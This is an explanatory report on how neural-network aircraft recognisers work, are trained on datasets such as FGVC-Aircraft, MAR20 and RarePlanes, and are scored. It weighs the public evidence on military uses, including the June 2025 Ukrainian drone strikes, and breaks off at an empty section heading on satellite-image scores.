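# Reliability and adversarial robustness of image-based aircraft recognition in defence and aviation

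## What does an aircraft recognition system do, and where is it used?

Image-based aircraft recognition software automatically finds and names aircraft in pictures. Intelligence analysts use it to count bombers on an airfield from satellite photographs, and drone makers want to use it to steer weapons. In civil aviation, closely related software detects runways, birds and other traffic. Nearly all of this software now uses deep neural networks, which are long chains of simple arithmetic whose settings are learned from example images rather than written by a programmer. In this report, "recogniser" means the whole system, from incoming image to reported aircraft, including the networks inside it.

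### Three tasks in one picture

Take an overhead photograph of a military airfield. On the concrete stand a Tu-95, a Soviet-era bomber with swept wings and four propeller engines; an An-12, a transport that also has four propeller engines but straight wings; and a Tu-22M3, a jet bomber whose wings swing back in flight. A fuel truck stands between them. Software can do three different jobs with this picture:

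- **Say that an aircraft is present.** The output is a single yes for the whole photograph, and it would be the same yes for one aircraft or thirty. That is enough to sort a pile of satellite images into those worth a human look and those not.
- **Locate each aircraft.** A detector draws a box around every object it finds and puts a label on each box, which may be no more specific than "aircraft". Now the software can count. It can also go wrong in two ways, by missing the An-12 or by boxing the truck.
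- **Name the type.** A classifier takes one image, often the crop inside one box, and assigns it a label from a fixed list. Separating a Tu-95 from a Tu-22M3 is fairly coarse work. Separating two variants of the Tu-95 is fine-grained recognition, where the telling differences may cover only a handful of pixels.

Some networks locate and name aircraft in one pass, while other recognisers run a detector first and then run a classifier on the cropped images. Either kind of system can succeed at one job and fail at the next, for example by placing a box perfectly but giving the aircraft the wrong name. When a company or an army announces that its software "identifies aircraft", the phrase could refer to any of the three jobs.

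### From pixels to percentages

A computer represents a colour image as a grid of pixels, each with three numbers for red, green and blue. A crop of 224 by 224 pixels, a common size, therefore contains 150,528 numbers.

The network's early layers multiply small neighbourhoods of pixel values by stored weights and add up the results. With suitable weights, the sum is large at edges, where brightness changes sharply. Later layers do the same to the output of earlier ones, combining edges into corners and curves, and these into patterns associated with a swept wing or a row of engines. These intermediate numbers are called features. During training, an algorithm repeatedly adjusts the weights to reduce errors on labelled images, so the features are whatever helped to separate the classes in those images, rather than patterns chosen by a person. They might reflect wing shape or, just as easily,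 the colour of the concrete under one type of aircraft.

The last layer turns features into class scores. For each type on the list it holds one weight per feature, multiplies, and adds everything up. The scores can be any numbers, positive or negative, so a formula called softmax converts them into percentages. If the scores are z₁, z₂ and so on up to z_K for K classes, the share of class i is

p_i = e^(z_i) / (e^(z₁) + e^(z₂) + … + e^(z_K))

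where e is about 2.718. Raising e to each score makes every number positive, and dividing by the total makes the shares add up to 100%. Suppose that the crop with the Tu-95 produces scores of 3, 2 and 0:

| Type | Score | e^score | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tu-95 | 3 | 20.09 | 70.5% |
| An-12 | 2 | 7.39 | 26.0% |
| Tu-22M3 | 0 | 1.00 | 3.5% |

The An-12 comes second, as one might hope given the four propeller engines. So far so good.

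If the same classifier is given the crop with the fuel truck, none of the listed types fits, and the scores might drop to −1, −2 and −4. The shares are still 70.5%, 26.0% and 3.5%, exactly as before, because lowering every score by 4 multiplies the top and bottom of the fraction by the same factor. Softmax depends only on the differences between scores, so the percentages don't show that all the scores were low. And since the shares must add up to 100% over the three listed types, none is left for "none of these". Even three equal scores would give each type a third, and software that reports the top of the list would still have to break the tie and print a name.

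So "70.5% Tu-95" only compares the Tu-95 with two alternatives. Testing is needed to show whether the score is calibrated, meaning that about seven in ten crops with that score really show a Tu-95. To avoid forcing a match, detectors typically include a "background" option or drop boxes whose score falls below a threshold. Either method would probably exclude the truck, since trucks are common in training images. An aircraft type missing from the list is harder to exclude because it has wings and engines and looks much like the listed types.

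The two dominant network designs are the convolutional network and the vision transformer. A convolutional network slides the same small filters over the whole image, so a wing edge gives the same response in the top left corner as in the middle. Each layer draws on a slightly wider area of the image than the one before. A vision transformer cuts the image into patches (16 by 16 pixels in the original version) and computes how much weight each patch should give every other patch, so a nose and a tail at opposite ends of the crop can influence each other from the first layer. The convolutional design assumes that nearby pixels belong together, so it usually needs fewer training images, while transformers tend to gain more from very large collections. For naming aircraft types, both normally end in class scores and a softmax, which divides a total probability of 1 among the known types, so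 either network can label a fuel truck as an aircraft.

### What each kind of image leaves out

A photograph from the ground shows an aircraft's tail fin, windows, engine shape and painted markings. The outline of the wings is mostly lost, because a side view flattens it into a thin line. Other aircraft, vehicles and hangars can also block part of the view.

Satellite photographs, by contrast, show wingspan and wing shape clearly but hide the side profile and much of the painted lettering. Their resolution also limits the detail they show. At 30 centimetres per pixel, about the best that commercial satellites offer, the 50-metre wingspan of a Tu-95 covers about 167 pixels, the 10-metre span of a small fighter covers only 33, and a one-metre fitting under the wing covers about three. Cloud and darkness block the view altogether. A drone can get closer and choose its angle, but that angle then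 changes from second to second, and motion blur and a cheap camera may degrade the image.

Infrared cameras record heat, so they work at night. A running engine appears bright in the image, but paint and markings mostly don't show. An aircraft that has been parked with its engines off for hours can be hard to distinguish from concrete at the same temperature.

Synthetic aperture radar (SAR) on a satellite or aircraft sends out microwave pulses as it moves and combines the echoes into an image. It provides its own illumination, so it works by day or night, and it can see through cloud. The image has no colour and looks little like a photograph. Metal corners appear as bright spots, smooth surfaces that reflect the pulse away appear dark, and a modest change of angle can completely rearrange the bright spots. People can still learn a lot from these images. *Operation Spiderweb* (2025), by the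 defence-intelligence company Janes, used a SAR image to show four destroyed Tu-95MS bombers and a destroyed An-12 at Olenegorsk, an air base in Russia's far north. But the company's analysts also had video of the attack and ordinary satellite images from before and after, so they didn't have to identify the aircraft from the radar image alone.

### Military uses, and how good the evidence is

The best-known military programme is Project Maven. The US Department of Defense set it up in 2017 to run detectors over drone video, which was arriving faster than analysts could watch it. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which handles satellite imagery for the US armed forces and intelligence services, later took over much of the work, and the programme now also covers satellite images. The detectors box and label objects of military interest, and human analysts then judge what the objects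 are. Official documents and named officials confirm that US forces use Maven, but it is much harder to establish from public material how reliably it tells one aircraft type from another.

A more recent test, on the American F-35 stealth fighter, probably did not involve aircraft recognition, and the AI most likely identified radars by their transmissions. Semafor's *Fighter jet uses AI to better identify targets for the first time* (2026) reported the test in February 2026 without naming the sensor. Lockheed Martin (2026), the manufacturer, announced that on a flight from Nellis Air Force Base in Nevada its model had "resolved ID ambiguities among emitters" and had put its own identification on the pilot's display. Breaking Defense's *Lockheed test-flies F-35 with artificial intelligence to quickly ID unknown contacts* (2026) pointed out that in military usage "emitters" typically means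 sources of radio signals, such as radars and communication sets, rather than anything an infrared or optical camera picks up. The company has released few other details.

The case is still instructive because the F-35 also relies on a fixed list. Trevithick (2026) explains in *AI Is Now Helping The F-35 Spot Enemy Air Defenses* that the jet compares incoming signals with a stored library of radio signatures, and that a familiar radar in an unfamiliar mode may match nothing in it. Trevithick also describes F-35 patrols along NATO's eastern flank after Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022, when pilots knew from intelligence that they were facing an SA-20, a Russian air-defence missile system, but the aircraft failed to identify it. In the test of Lockheed Martin's Project Overwatch, engineers labelled new emitters after the jet landed, retrained the model within minutes and loaded it for the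 next flight. The pilot saw the old system's identification alongside the new model's, which is a sensible way to try out an unproven classifier. Lockheed Martin paid for the work itself and gave no accuracy figure. The test is decent evidence that a trained model can run on a fighter's own computers and feed the pilot's display, but it provides no evidence about image recognition.

Semafor also noted that good training data on hostile aircraft are scarce because countries hide what their aircraft can do. However, data on the outward appearance of old Soviet bombers can be collected at museums.

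### The museum bombers and the strikes of June 2025

On 1 June 2025 the Security Service of Ukraine (SBU) launched small explosive drones from trucks near Russian air bases, some of them thousands of kilometres from Ukraine. The SBU claims in *June 1, 2025* that 117 drones attacked four airfields and destroyed 41 aircraft. Janes could confirm that 12 aircraft were destroyed and two damaged, with eight more possibly damaged.

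Within a day, news sites were reporting that the drones had carried software trained on retired bombers at an aviation museum in the Ukrainian city of Poltava. The story spread widely from very few sources. Litnarovych's *Museum Bombers Reportedly Helped Ukraine Strike Russian Air Bases. Here’s How* and Euromaidan Press' *At least 150 AI-guided Ukrainian drones strike 41 Russian aircraft* both attribute it to an outlet called Clash Report. Kyiv Post (2025) instead credits the Ukrainian site Antikor with the report that military intelligence officers took hundreds of pictures of the bombers from every conceivable angle. The text of that article survives as a repost in GIPI's *Ukraine Trained AI for Its ‘Spiders Web’ Airfield Drone Attacks*. The research institute Chatham House later introduced the claim with "reports suggest" in *Ukraine’s Operation Spider’s Web is a game-changer for modern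 drone warfare* (2025).

The versions are also not fully consistent. Clash Report dates the scanning of the aircraft to 2024, while Kyiv Post dates the start of the plan to 2023. Both credit military intelligence, which is a different agency from the SBU that carried out the strikes. Litnarovych writes that the museum aircraft provided "radar profiles", which would be of no use to a drone that navigates by camera. The story could still be true, since agencies cooperate and reporters get technical details wrong, but these accounts are weak support for such a widely repeated claim.

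According to CSIS's *How Ukraine’s Operation “Spider’s Web” Redefines Asymmetric Warfare*, each drone carried a webcam, a small onboard computer and a modem, and pilots outside Russia controlled the drones through Russian mobile networks with the help of ArduPilot, a free autopilot program that hobbyists use. CSIS thinks the museum aircraft probably supplied training data for software that helped the pilots hit weak points, but says nobody has publicly confirmed an AI-assisted autonomous strike. Federico Borsari, writing for the think tank CEPA, also thinks machine vision may have guided the final seconds of flight, but finds no direct evidence of it.

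In a statement quoted by Janes, the Security Service of Ukraine (SBU) said that some drones lost their signal and "switched to performing a mission using artificial intelligence along a preplanned route", after which the warhead went off on contact with the target. Little of this requires image recognition, since an ordinary autopilot can follow a preplanned route to a set of coordinates and a contact fuse needs no camera. When the agency's head, Vasyl Maliuk, described the operation on television, he credited its best drone operators. The account in the SBU's *‘Spider Web’ is the result of a unique symbiosis between human intelligence* contains nothing about AI or museums.

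The Moscow Times' *We Analyzed New Drone Footage of Ukraine’s Operation Spider’s Web* (2025) found that drones closed in on the wings of Tu-95s and landed on the radar domes of two A-50 early-warning aircraft. One would expect such precise flying from software trained on the weak points of each aircraft type, but also from a skilled pilot who had studied a marked-up drawing.

The day after the strikes, the Institute for the Study of War, an American research group that follows the war daily, published a much more sceptical assessment of drone software, *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* (2025), which did not discuss the strikes. It reported that neither side was using AI drones at scale. The "machine vision" drones then in service used lock-on, in which an operator picks a target and the software memorises that piece of the image and follows it. This is tracking, which uses no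 list of types and works the same way whatever the object is. The report says such drones "cannot independently distinguish targets". The tracking was also unreliable. In one video from early 2024, a Russian Lancet drone locked onto an armoured vehicle, swerved at the last moment and hit a pile of debris. A Ukrainian manufacturer said in May 2025 that the cameras on small attack drones couldn't recognise targets 500 metres away.

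The same assessment also reports contrary claims, including a Ukrainian minister's announcement of a "mothership" drone whose two attack drones could find and strike targets, including aircraft, by themselves. The institute thought it unclear how autonomous such systems really were. Its doubts also concern the front line, where vehicles move and crews hide them. A 50-metre bomber standing in the open at a known airfield is far easier to recognise, and the institute expected that early AI drones might specialise in certain kinds of target, including aircraft. Its scepticism therefore doesn't rule out the use of a narrow recogniser at Olenegorsk.

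It is plausible that Ukrainian officers photographed the museum bombers and that someone trained a network on the pictures. It has not been shown that such a network chose or steered towards even one aircraft on 1 June. If it did, recognition would have been difficult, because a museum offers clean aircraft in familiar surroundings, whereas many of those in the Moscow Times footage had car tyres spread over their wings.

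### Civil uses

Civil aviation has less need to identify aircraft types from images, because airliners broadcast their identity by radio. It is more interested in related tasks that use the same kinds of network. Runway recognition finds the edges or corners of the runway in images from a forward-facing camera. Software then calculates the aircraft's position relative to the landing point, to supplement radio beacons and satellite navigation. Traffic detection looks for gliders, small drones and other aircraft that carry no transponder and may be only a few dark pixels against the sky until shortly before they become dangerous. Cameras near airports can detect birds so that staff can scare them off or warn pilots. Because a missed detection can lead to a collision, aviation authorities require evidence about the training images and the testing before a crew may rely on such a function.

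## How is a recogniser built, and from which images does it learn?

Software that finds bombers and software that finds runways are built in much the same way. The builders collect and label images and set some aside for testing. They then take a network already trained on everyday photographs, train it further on the remaining images, and choose the minimum score for reporting a detection. The images matter most, because the network can't learn a distinction that the images and labels don't contain.

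### Collecting the images

Few people can name an aircraft variant from a photograph, and many of those who can are hobbyists. For *Fine-Grained Visual Classification of Aircraft*, Maji, Rahtu and colleagues (2013) therefore asked about twenty photographers on Airliners.net, a website where aircraft spotters post captioned pictures, for permission to use their work. About ten agreed. Their roughly 70,000 photographs covered thousands of aircraft models, with thousands of pictures for each popular Boeing or Airbus variant but perhaps a dozen for a rare one. The researchers kept the 100 most common variants and 100 pictures of each. The resulting dataset, FGVC-Aircraft, is still used to study fine-grained recognition.

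A program chose those 100 pictures. It scored every pair of pictures of a variant for likely similarity, using only the photographer, time, airline and airport, and then repeatedly added the picture least similar to those already in the set. Simple classifiers scored substantially lower on the selected pictures, presumably because they could no longer benefit from runs of near-identical shots.

Researchers usually build satellite image collections by choosing locations first, rather than aircraft types. *MAR20* (Yu, Cheng and colleagues, 2023) uses Google Earth images of 60 military airfields. *FAIR1M* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2021) combines images from Google Earth and China's Gaofen satellites, and labels ships, vehicles, sports courts and roads as well as airliners. *RarePlanes* (Shermeyer, Hossler and colleagues, 2020) drew most of its airfields at random from different climate zones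 in the United States and Europe, so that the backgrounds would vary, and added computer-generated images. *SAR-AIRcraft-1.0* (Wang, Kang and colleagues, 2023) uses SAR images from the radar satellite Gaofen-3. The images in this collection have a resolution of one metre, according to *Knowledge-Informed Neural Network for Complex-Valued SAR Image Recognition* (2025).

| Collection | Images | View | Aircraft classes | Labelled aircraft | Form of label |
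|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGVC-Aircraft | 10,000 spotter photographs | Mostly from the ground | 100 variants, 70 families, 30 manufacturers | 10,000 | Upright box, three-level name |
| MAR20 | 3,842 satellite images | From above | 20 military types | 22,341 | Upright and rotated boxes, type |
| FAIR1M | 15,266 satellite images | From above | 10 airliner types and "other" | Part of 1.02 million objects | Rotated box, type |
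| RarePlanes | 253 satellite scenes, 50,000 synthetic images | From above, up to 30° off vertical | 7 roles, 10 attributes | 14,707 real, 629,551 synthetic | Nose, wingtips and tail, plus attributes |
| SAR-AIRcraft-1.0 | 4,368 radar images | Radar from orbit | 6 airliner types and "other" | 16,463 | Box, type |

MAR20 is the only one of the five that consists entirely of named military types. Its labels are bare codes, which *Beyond Open Vocabulary* (2026) translates: A6 is the Russian Su-24 fighter-bomber, A7 the American C-130 transport and A20 the KC-10 tanker. FGVC-Aircraft includes a few military aircraft, such as the An-12, but not the Tu-95. *Automated Classification of Military Aircraft Using Deep Neural Networks* (Mukherjee, Zahra and colleagues, 2025) covers 74 military types, including the F-35 and the B-52. The radar collection names only airliners, so it is little help in telling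 bombers apart through cloud.

### Labelling

Drawing a box around an aircraft takes no expertise, so Maji and colleagues paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, to do it. Workers earned three cents for every ten images, and three workers boxed each image. The job cost $110 and took less than two days. Naming the aircraft types would have cost more, but the spotters had already supplied the names.

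Even with expert captions, someone has to decide which differences between aircraft justify separate labels. Boeing used to include a customer code in its model names, so a 737-7H4 and a 737-76N are both 737-700s and may look identical from outside. Maji and colleagues merged 87 such models into one variant, the 737-700. They then grouped variants into families, such as all 737s, and families by manufacturer.

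People who label satellite images must judge an aircraft's type from its shape. For FAIR1M, annotators worked in pairs and redid each other's labels, a supervisor checked the merged result, and experts in satellite imagery checked it again. Objects that were hard to recognise went into the "other" category, which reduces labelling errors in the named classes but also removes difficult aircraft from them. Sun and colleagues also set a minimum object size of 16 pixels. In their coarsest images, at 0.8 metres per pixel, that is about 13 metres, so a light aircraft with an 11-metre wingspan would probably get no label.

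The RarePlanes dataset labels each aircraft with its features and role, but not its type name. Labellers marked the nose, tail and both wingtips of each aircraft so that software can calculate its length and wingspan. Specialists then recorded features visible from above, such as wing shape and number of engines, and used them to assign a role such as "military bomber". Users can combine these features into up to 110 classes of their own.

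### Splitting into training and test sets

Builders divide the labelled images into a training set for adjusting the weights, a validation set for comparing settings, and a test set that they should use only once, at the end. FGVC-Aircraft comes divided into thirds, each with 33 or 34 images of every variant. For FAIR1M, the organisers release the test images without labels, and researchers submit their detections to a server for scoring.

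The test images should also be independent of the training images, which is hard to arrange. Maji and colleagues considered keeping each photographer's pictures in one part of the dataset but found this too complicated, so the same ten people supplied both the training and the test pictures. In RarePlanes, one airfield can appear in both sets on different dates. MAR20 has on average 64 images per airfield, so a random split would put nearly every airfield in both sets and let a network score better by recognising the airfield's surface instead of the aircraft.

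Researchers also change the benchmark's rules. *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), a study of the features inside a trained network, re-divided FGVC-Aircraft into 80% training, 10% validation and 10% test images. It also cropped the images with the supplied boxes, although the dataset's creators forbid using them in the test. This is fine for studying features, but it makes the task easier than the original benchmark, and a score from one set-up is a poor guide to performance on the other.

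### From everyday photographs to aircraft

A network with millions of weights can memorise 33 pictures of a variant without learning anything that helps it recognise new ones. Builders therefore usually start with a network already trained to sort ImageNet, a collection of more than a million everyday photographs, rather than with random weights. Many of the features it has learned are also useful for recognising aircraft. The benefit may be smaller for aircraft than for some other subjects, since ImageNet contains fewer aeroplanes than birds, as *Bilinear CNNs for Fine-grained Visual Recognition* (2015) points out. A newer option is self-supervised pretraining, in which the network learns from unlabelled images, for example by predicting parts that the software has hidden. *RarePlanes Soar Higher* (2023) reports that this method improves accuracy without extra labelling, which makes it attractive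 for satellite work, where unlabelled images are plentiful.

In the next step, fine-tuning, the builders replace the last layer with one that has an output for each aircraft class, and continue training in small steps to avoid wiping out the useful features. *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* describes fine-tuning ConvNeXt-Tiny, a convolutional network, on batches of 32 images. The learning rate, which sets the size of each adjustment, started at 0.00005 and gradually fell to 0.000001. The version from the twelfth pass through the training images was kept because it did best on the validation set. Longer training can keep improving the fit to the training images while the results on new ones get worse.

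During training, builders also augment the images by showing the network altered copies. Shermeyer and colleagues blurred their images and changed the contrast and brightness. Builders have to judge which changes shouldn't affect the answer. A satellite image is still realistic when turned by 90 degrees, but an upside-down photograph of an airliner on a runway is of little use. Heavy blur may erase the detail that separates two variants.

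The last choice is the score threshold. A low threshold raises recall, the share of real aircraft that the recogniser reports, but usually lowers precision, the share of its reports that are correct. Wang and colleagues tested two detectors on radar images. Scaled to 1,000 real aircraft, one found 795 with about 98 false alarms, and the other found 888 with about 654. These are different networks, but changing the threshold of a single network involves a similar trade-off. An analyst who checks every report might accept the extra false alarms, but the designer of a weapon should not. Developers should choose the threshold on the validation set, because tuning it on the test images inflates the final score.

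### Why aircraft look alike, and what builders do about it

The Boeing 737-300 and 737-400 differ mainly in length, by about three metres. A single side-on photograph gives little sense of scale, and Maji and colleagues suggest that counting the windows may be the best way to tell such variants apart. Two aircraft of the same variant can also differ completely in colour because they fly for different airlines, so the network has to classify variants by small structural differences despite large differences in paint.

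Aircraft may also be tiny in satellite images. *Towards Autonomous Aircraft Surveillance from Nanosatellites* (2026) reports that in HRPlanesV2, another public collection, 62.2% of civil aircraft and 26.8% of military aircraft each fill less than 1% of the image. In an 800-by-800 image, 1% is a patch of 80 by 80 pixels. Yu and colleagues note that season, light, haze and obstructions also change how a single type looks. In radar images, an aircraft's smooth skin leaves few distinctive features, according to *Predicting Gradient is Better* (2023).

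One response is to make the network focus on parts of the aircraft. The method in *Bilinear CNNs for Fine-grained Visual Recognition* multiplies two sets of features at each position in the image and adds up the products. A large product means two patterns, such as an engine and a certain kind of mounting, occur in the same place. Training needs only the name of the aircraft, so nobody has to mark the parts by hand.

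A rotated box is turned to line up with the object it surrounds. An upright box around a ship lying diagonally contains mostly water, and a rotated box cuts most of it out. Aircraft benefit less because they are roughly cross-shaped, and at 45 degrees the upright box can even be the tighter of the two. For aircraft, the heading is more useful than a tighter box, because if the detector estimates where the nose points, the recogniser can turn every crop nose-up and the classifier has to learn each type in only one orientation.

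Higher resolution is the most direct remedy. Three metres of fuselage cover ten pixels at 30 centimetres per pixel but fewer than four at 80 centimetres. Length is easier to measure from above than from the side if the recogniser preserves scale, but many systems resize every crop to the same size before classifying it, which discards the absolute length. The advertised resolution can also slightly overstate the detail in an image. The WorldView-3 satellite, which supplied the real RarePlanes images, records brightness at 31 to 39 centimetres per pixel but colour only at 1.24 to 1.56 metres, and software merges the two.

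With a hierarchy of labels, a recogniser can still report "737" when its scores for the 737-300 and the 737-400 are close. Training on detailed labels can also help it recognise families. Maji and colleagues, using a method from before deep learning, got much better results for families by training on variants and merging the answers than by training on families directly. The evidence from newer detectors is mixed. *Balanced Hierarchical Contrastive Learning with Decoupled Queries for Fine-grained Object Detection* (2025) presents a method that makes the features of objects more similar if they share a label at any level of the hierarchy. On a later version of FAIR1M, the method scored higher than an existing detector, PETDet, on several kinds of ship but lower on nine of the ten airliner types.

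### Inside a detector from 2026

*WS-YOLO* (Lei, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a small detector for satellite images that combines fine detail with wider context. It belongs to the YOLO ("you only look once") family of single-pass detectors. It has about 2.5 million weights, very few by current standards, and the researchers trained it on a gaming graphics card.

Most MAR20 images measure 800 by 800 pixels. The first part of the network, the backbone, passes the image through four stages of convolutions, each producing a coarser grid of features. Two more modules then give each position on the coarsest grid information about its surroundings.

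Coarse features help the network identify an object, but a small aircraft almost disappears in them. The second part of the network, the neck, therefore enlarges the coarse grids and joins them to finer ones saved from earlier stages. Three detection heads then produce boxes and class scores from grids whose cells are 8, 16 and 32 pixels wide. At 30 centimetres per pixel, a fighter with a ten-metre wingspan spans about four cells of the finest grid and one of the coarsest. A Tu-95 spans about 21 cells of the finest grid and five of the coarsest.

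The new component, the Enhanced Fine-grained Module, divides the features into two halves. One half goes through a chain of small convolutions, and the module keeps the result of every step to preserve early detail. For the other half, the module calculates the average and maximum of each feature over the whole image. A tiny network turns these two values into a weight between 0 and 1, and the module multiplies the feature by it. If a feature responds mainly to taxiway markings, training can push its weight towards zero. The module then combines all the results.

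Lei and colleagues used 2,306 MAR20 images for training and 768 each for validation and testing. They don't report whether they kept all images of an airfield in the same set. Unusually, they started from random weights and used no augmentation, to compare several networks on equal terms. Adding the module raised mean average precision (mAP), the usual score for detectors, from 98.40% to 98.92%, but cut the speed from about 243 to 181 images per second. They report results from only one random seed, so the half-point gain could be due to chance.

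### When few images of a type exist

An air force may have the fewest pictures of the aircraft it most wants to recognise. On FAIR1M, all five detectors that Sun and colleagues tested with rotated boxes scored below 2% on two Chinese airliners, the C919 and the ARJ21, compared with 48% to 74% on the Boeing 747. They attribute the low scores to the rarity of the two aircraft and call for methods that learn from a few examples. Huang, Zhang and Weng (2025), in *Airborne electro-optical target recognition algorithms*, still list this as unsolved.

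If a museum owns the aircraft, a recogniser's developers can photograph it there, as Ukrainian officers reportedly did with Soviet bombers. A more general method is to generate the images by computer. For RarePlanes, a simulator built models of 15 real locations from maps and overhead images, and a video-game engine placed 3D aircraft on them. The operators could vary the weather, sunlight, camera angle, vegetation and mix of aircraft. The images could be labelled automatically because the program had placed every aircraft itself.

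Shermeyer and colleagues trained Faster R-CNN, a widely used detector, on real images, on 45,000 synthetic images, and on the same synthetic images followed by about a tenth of the real ones. They tested all three versions on real images. The scores are mAP, where 100 is perfect and a box must fit tightly to earn full credit:

| Task | Real only | Synthetic only | Synthetic, then a tenth of the real images |
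|---|---|---|---|
| Find any aircraft | 73.3 | 54.9 | 69.2 |
| Find civil transports and sort them by size | 68.2 | 35.9 | 63.1 |
| – small ones | 66.7 | 27.7 | 56.7 |
| – large ones | 67.7 | 42.9 | 66.5 |

The detector performed badly when trained only on synthetic images, mistaking snow patches, ground markings and airport vehicles for aircraft. Adding a tenth of the real images to the training set brought it close to the version trained on all of them. The researchers reported that this detector and a second network, when trained on the mix, reached 91% to 96% of the scores they achieved with real images alone.

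The researchers conclude from the 2020 experiment that synthetic images greatly reduce the need for real ones, but they did not report how a network performed when trained on the tenth of the real images alone. Their networks were already trained on ImageNet, so that small set might have produced fairly good results by itself. IQT Labs' follow-up, *Synthesizing Robustness YOLTv4 Results Part 1*, adds to this doubt because careful augmentation of the real images helped with rare aircraft almost as much as synthetic images did. The 2020 experiment also did not involve rare types. The detector had to find aircraft in general and sort civil transports into three sizes, and performance fell most on the small ones, which were the hardest.

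Someone must first build an accurate 3D model, which can also be difficult for a foreign military aircraft. A Tu-95 is easy to model because people have photographed it for decades, but a model of a new stealth drone may be partly guesswork. Generative networks, which *Towards Autonomous Aircraft Surveillance from Nanosatellites* uses after ordinary augmentation, don't need a 3D model, but they can presumably add details that the real aircraft doesn't have.

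A recogniser can also learn features that many types share. A network that has learned to recognise swept wings and four propeller engines separately could, in principle, find a Tu-95 from a written description. *Physics-Driven Semantic Scattering Structure Understanding of Aircraft Target in SAR Images* (2026) labelled structural points on 2,990 aircraft in radar images, trained a network to find them on some types and tested it on others. Finding these points on an unfamiliar aircraft doesn't identify its type, but an analyst can use them to take measurements.

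### What the collections leave out

When curators remove images from a dataset, their choices all tend to favour common aircraft in clear view. Their reasons are mostly sensible, since an aircraft that an expert can't name has no reliable label to learn from. FGVC-Aircraft includes only the 100 most common variants, and its pictures are generally of good quality and show one well-centred aircraft. Sun and colleagues removed Gaofen images with a lot of cloud, noise or bright spots. RarePlanes is better in this respect, with cloud in 12.6% of its scenes and snow in 9.1%. However, its creators trained and tested only on tiles that contain at least one aircraft, so their experiment can't show how often the detector would raise false alarms over empty ground.

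*A Benchmark Dataset for Aircraft Detection in Optical Remote Sensing Imagery* criticises image collections for rarely combining varied aircraft with difficult surroundings. Gao, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *AADD*, add that most show parked aircraft from above. To fill this gap, they collected 4,121 video frames of aircraft in flight, training a network to select good-quality frames and then sorting those by hand. A drone's camera would capture many of the blurred and half-hidden views that such a filter removes.

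The labels in the five main collections don't record whether an aircraft is burnt out, half dismantled or covered with tyres, although FAIR1M's annotators did note when something hid part of an object. A recogniser trained on these collections might label a wreck at Olenegorsk "Tu-95", which wouldn't help an analyst count the bombers that can still fly.

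## How is accuracy measured, and what do the published scores show?

To score a recogniser, developers run it on test images whose correct answers they already know, and count how often it is right. Different ways of counting can give very different figures for the same set of answers, as an invented example shows. An airfield holds six Tu-95 bombers, four An-12 transports and a fuel truck, and a recogniser draws nine boxes:

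| Really there | Reported as Tu-95 | Reported as An-12 | Not reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six Tu-95s | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| Four An-12s | 1 | 3 | 0 |
| One fuel truck | 0 | 1 | 0 |

A table like this, called a confusion matrix, shows which types the recogniser mixes up. Each row is the actual type and each column is the recogniser's answer.

### From counts to scores

In this scene, precision is seven correct reports out of nine, or 78%, and recall is seven correctly reported aircraft out of ten, or 70%. The mislabelled An-12 lowers both figures because it counts as a false report of a Tu-95 and as a missed An-12. If an analyst only wants to count aircraft, the label doesn't matter, so precision rises to 89% and recall to 80%. Some papers combine precision and recall into an F1 score, which is 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), or 74% here when labels count.

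A classifier that labels one crop at a time always gives an answer, so the simplest score is accuracy, the share of crops it labels correctly. Accuracy is misleading when some aircraft types are much more common than others. For example, a classifier that labels every crop "airliner" is 95% accurate on a set of 95 airliners and five bombers. Class-normalised accuracy is the average of the accuracies for each type, which here is (100% + 0%) / 2 = 50%.

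Scoring a detector also requires a rule for when a box is close enough to count as correct. The usual measure is intersection over union (IoU), the area shared by the detector's box and the correct box divided by the total area they cover. Suppose both boxes around a Tu-95 measure 100 by 100 pixels, but the detector's box is 20 pixels too far right and 10 too low. They share 80 × 90 = 7,200 pixels and cover 20,000 − 7,200 = 12,800 in total, so the IoU is 0.56. Most tests require at least 0.5, so this box would pass. For a small fighter whose box is 33 pixels on each side, an error of only 7 pixels sideways and 3 vertically gives about the same IoU.

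Mean average precision (mAP) also takes the detector's confidence into account. Sort the five "Tu-95" boxes by score, and suppose that they are right, right, wrong, right and right. Each correct box finds another sixth of the bombers. At those four points precision is 1/1, 2/2, 3/4 and 4/5, and the two missed bombers add nothing, so the average precision (AP) is (1 + 1 + 0.75 + 0.8 + 0 + 0) / 6 = 59%. If the truck has the lowest score of the four "An-12" boxes, the AP for that type is (1 + 1 + 1 + 0) / 4 = 75%. The mAP is the mean of the two, 67%. In general, as *MKSNet* (2025), a paper on small objects in satellite images, defines it, AP is the area under the curve of precision against recall:

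AP = ∫₀¹ p(r) dr

where p(r) is the precision at recall r.

The truck doesn't lower the mAP, because its confidence score is lower than that of every An-12 the detector correctly found. An analyst using a confidence threshold low enough to include the truck would still see it labelled "An-12". The mAP is useful for comparing detectors, but an mAP of 67% doesn't mean that 67% of anything is correct. Many papers also give a stricter version, "mAP at 0.5 to 0.95", which averages the result over ten overlap thresholds in that range. The box with an IoU of 0.56 would pass at 0.50 and 0.55 and fail at the other eight.

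### Scores on photographs from the ground

The FGVC-Aircraft test measures how accurately a classifier can tell apart 100 aircraft variants in spotter photographs. Maji and colleagues' poster *FGVC-Aircraft* (2013) gives 48.7% for a good classifier of the time, before deep networks were used on this collection. *Beyond Frequency* (2025) reported 93.2% and claimed the record. In October 2026, Venkataramanan, Ickler and Denzler reported 94.0%, the best in their comparison, in *Learning Fine-Grained Visual Classification with Text as Privileged Information via Multimodal Distillation*.

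Venkataramanan and colleagues trained one network, the teacher, on photographs and descriptions generated by a Google language model. A second network was given only the photographs and learned to imitate the teacher's answers and internal features. An ordinary vision transformer scored 90.3%, but the researchers took that figure from earlier work, so its training may have differed in other ways. In a fairer comparison, they used the same two networks with five older imitation methods. The best of these reached 93.0%, so the new method seems to improve accuracy by about one percentage point.

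They also measured calibration with the expected calibration error, the average gap between a network's stated confidence and how often it is right. The error fell from 7.6 points for the ordinary transformer to 4.3. This would help users who rely on the percentage beside the label, even if accuracy stayed the same.

The 92.2% accuracy in *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* doesn't belong in this ranking because it comes from that study's easier set-up and is for recognising 70 families instead of 100 variants.

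### Scores on satellite images

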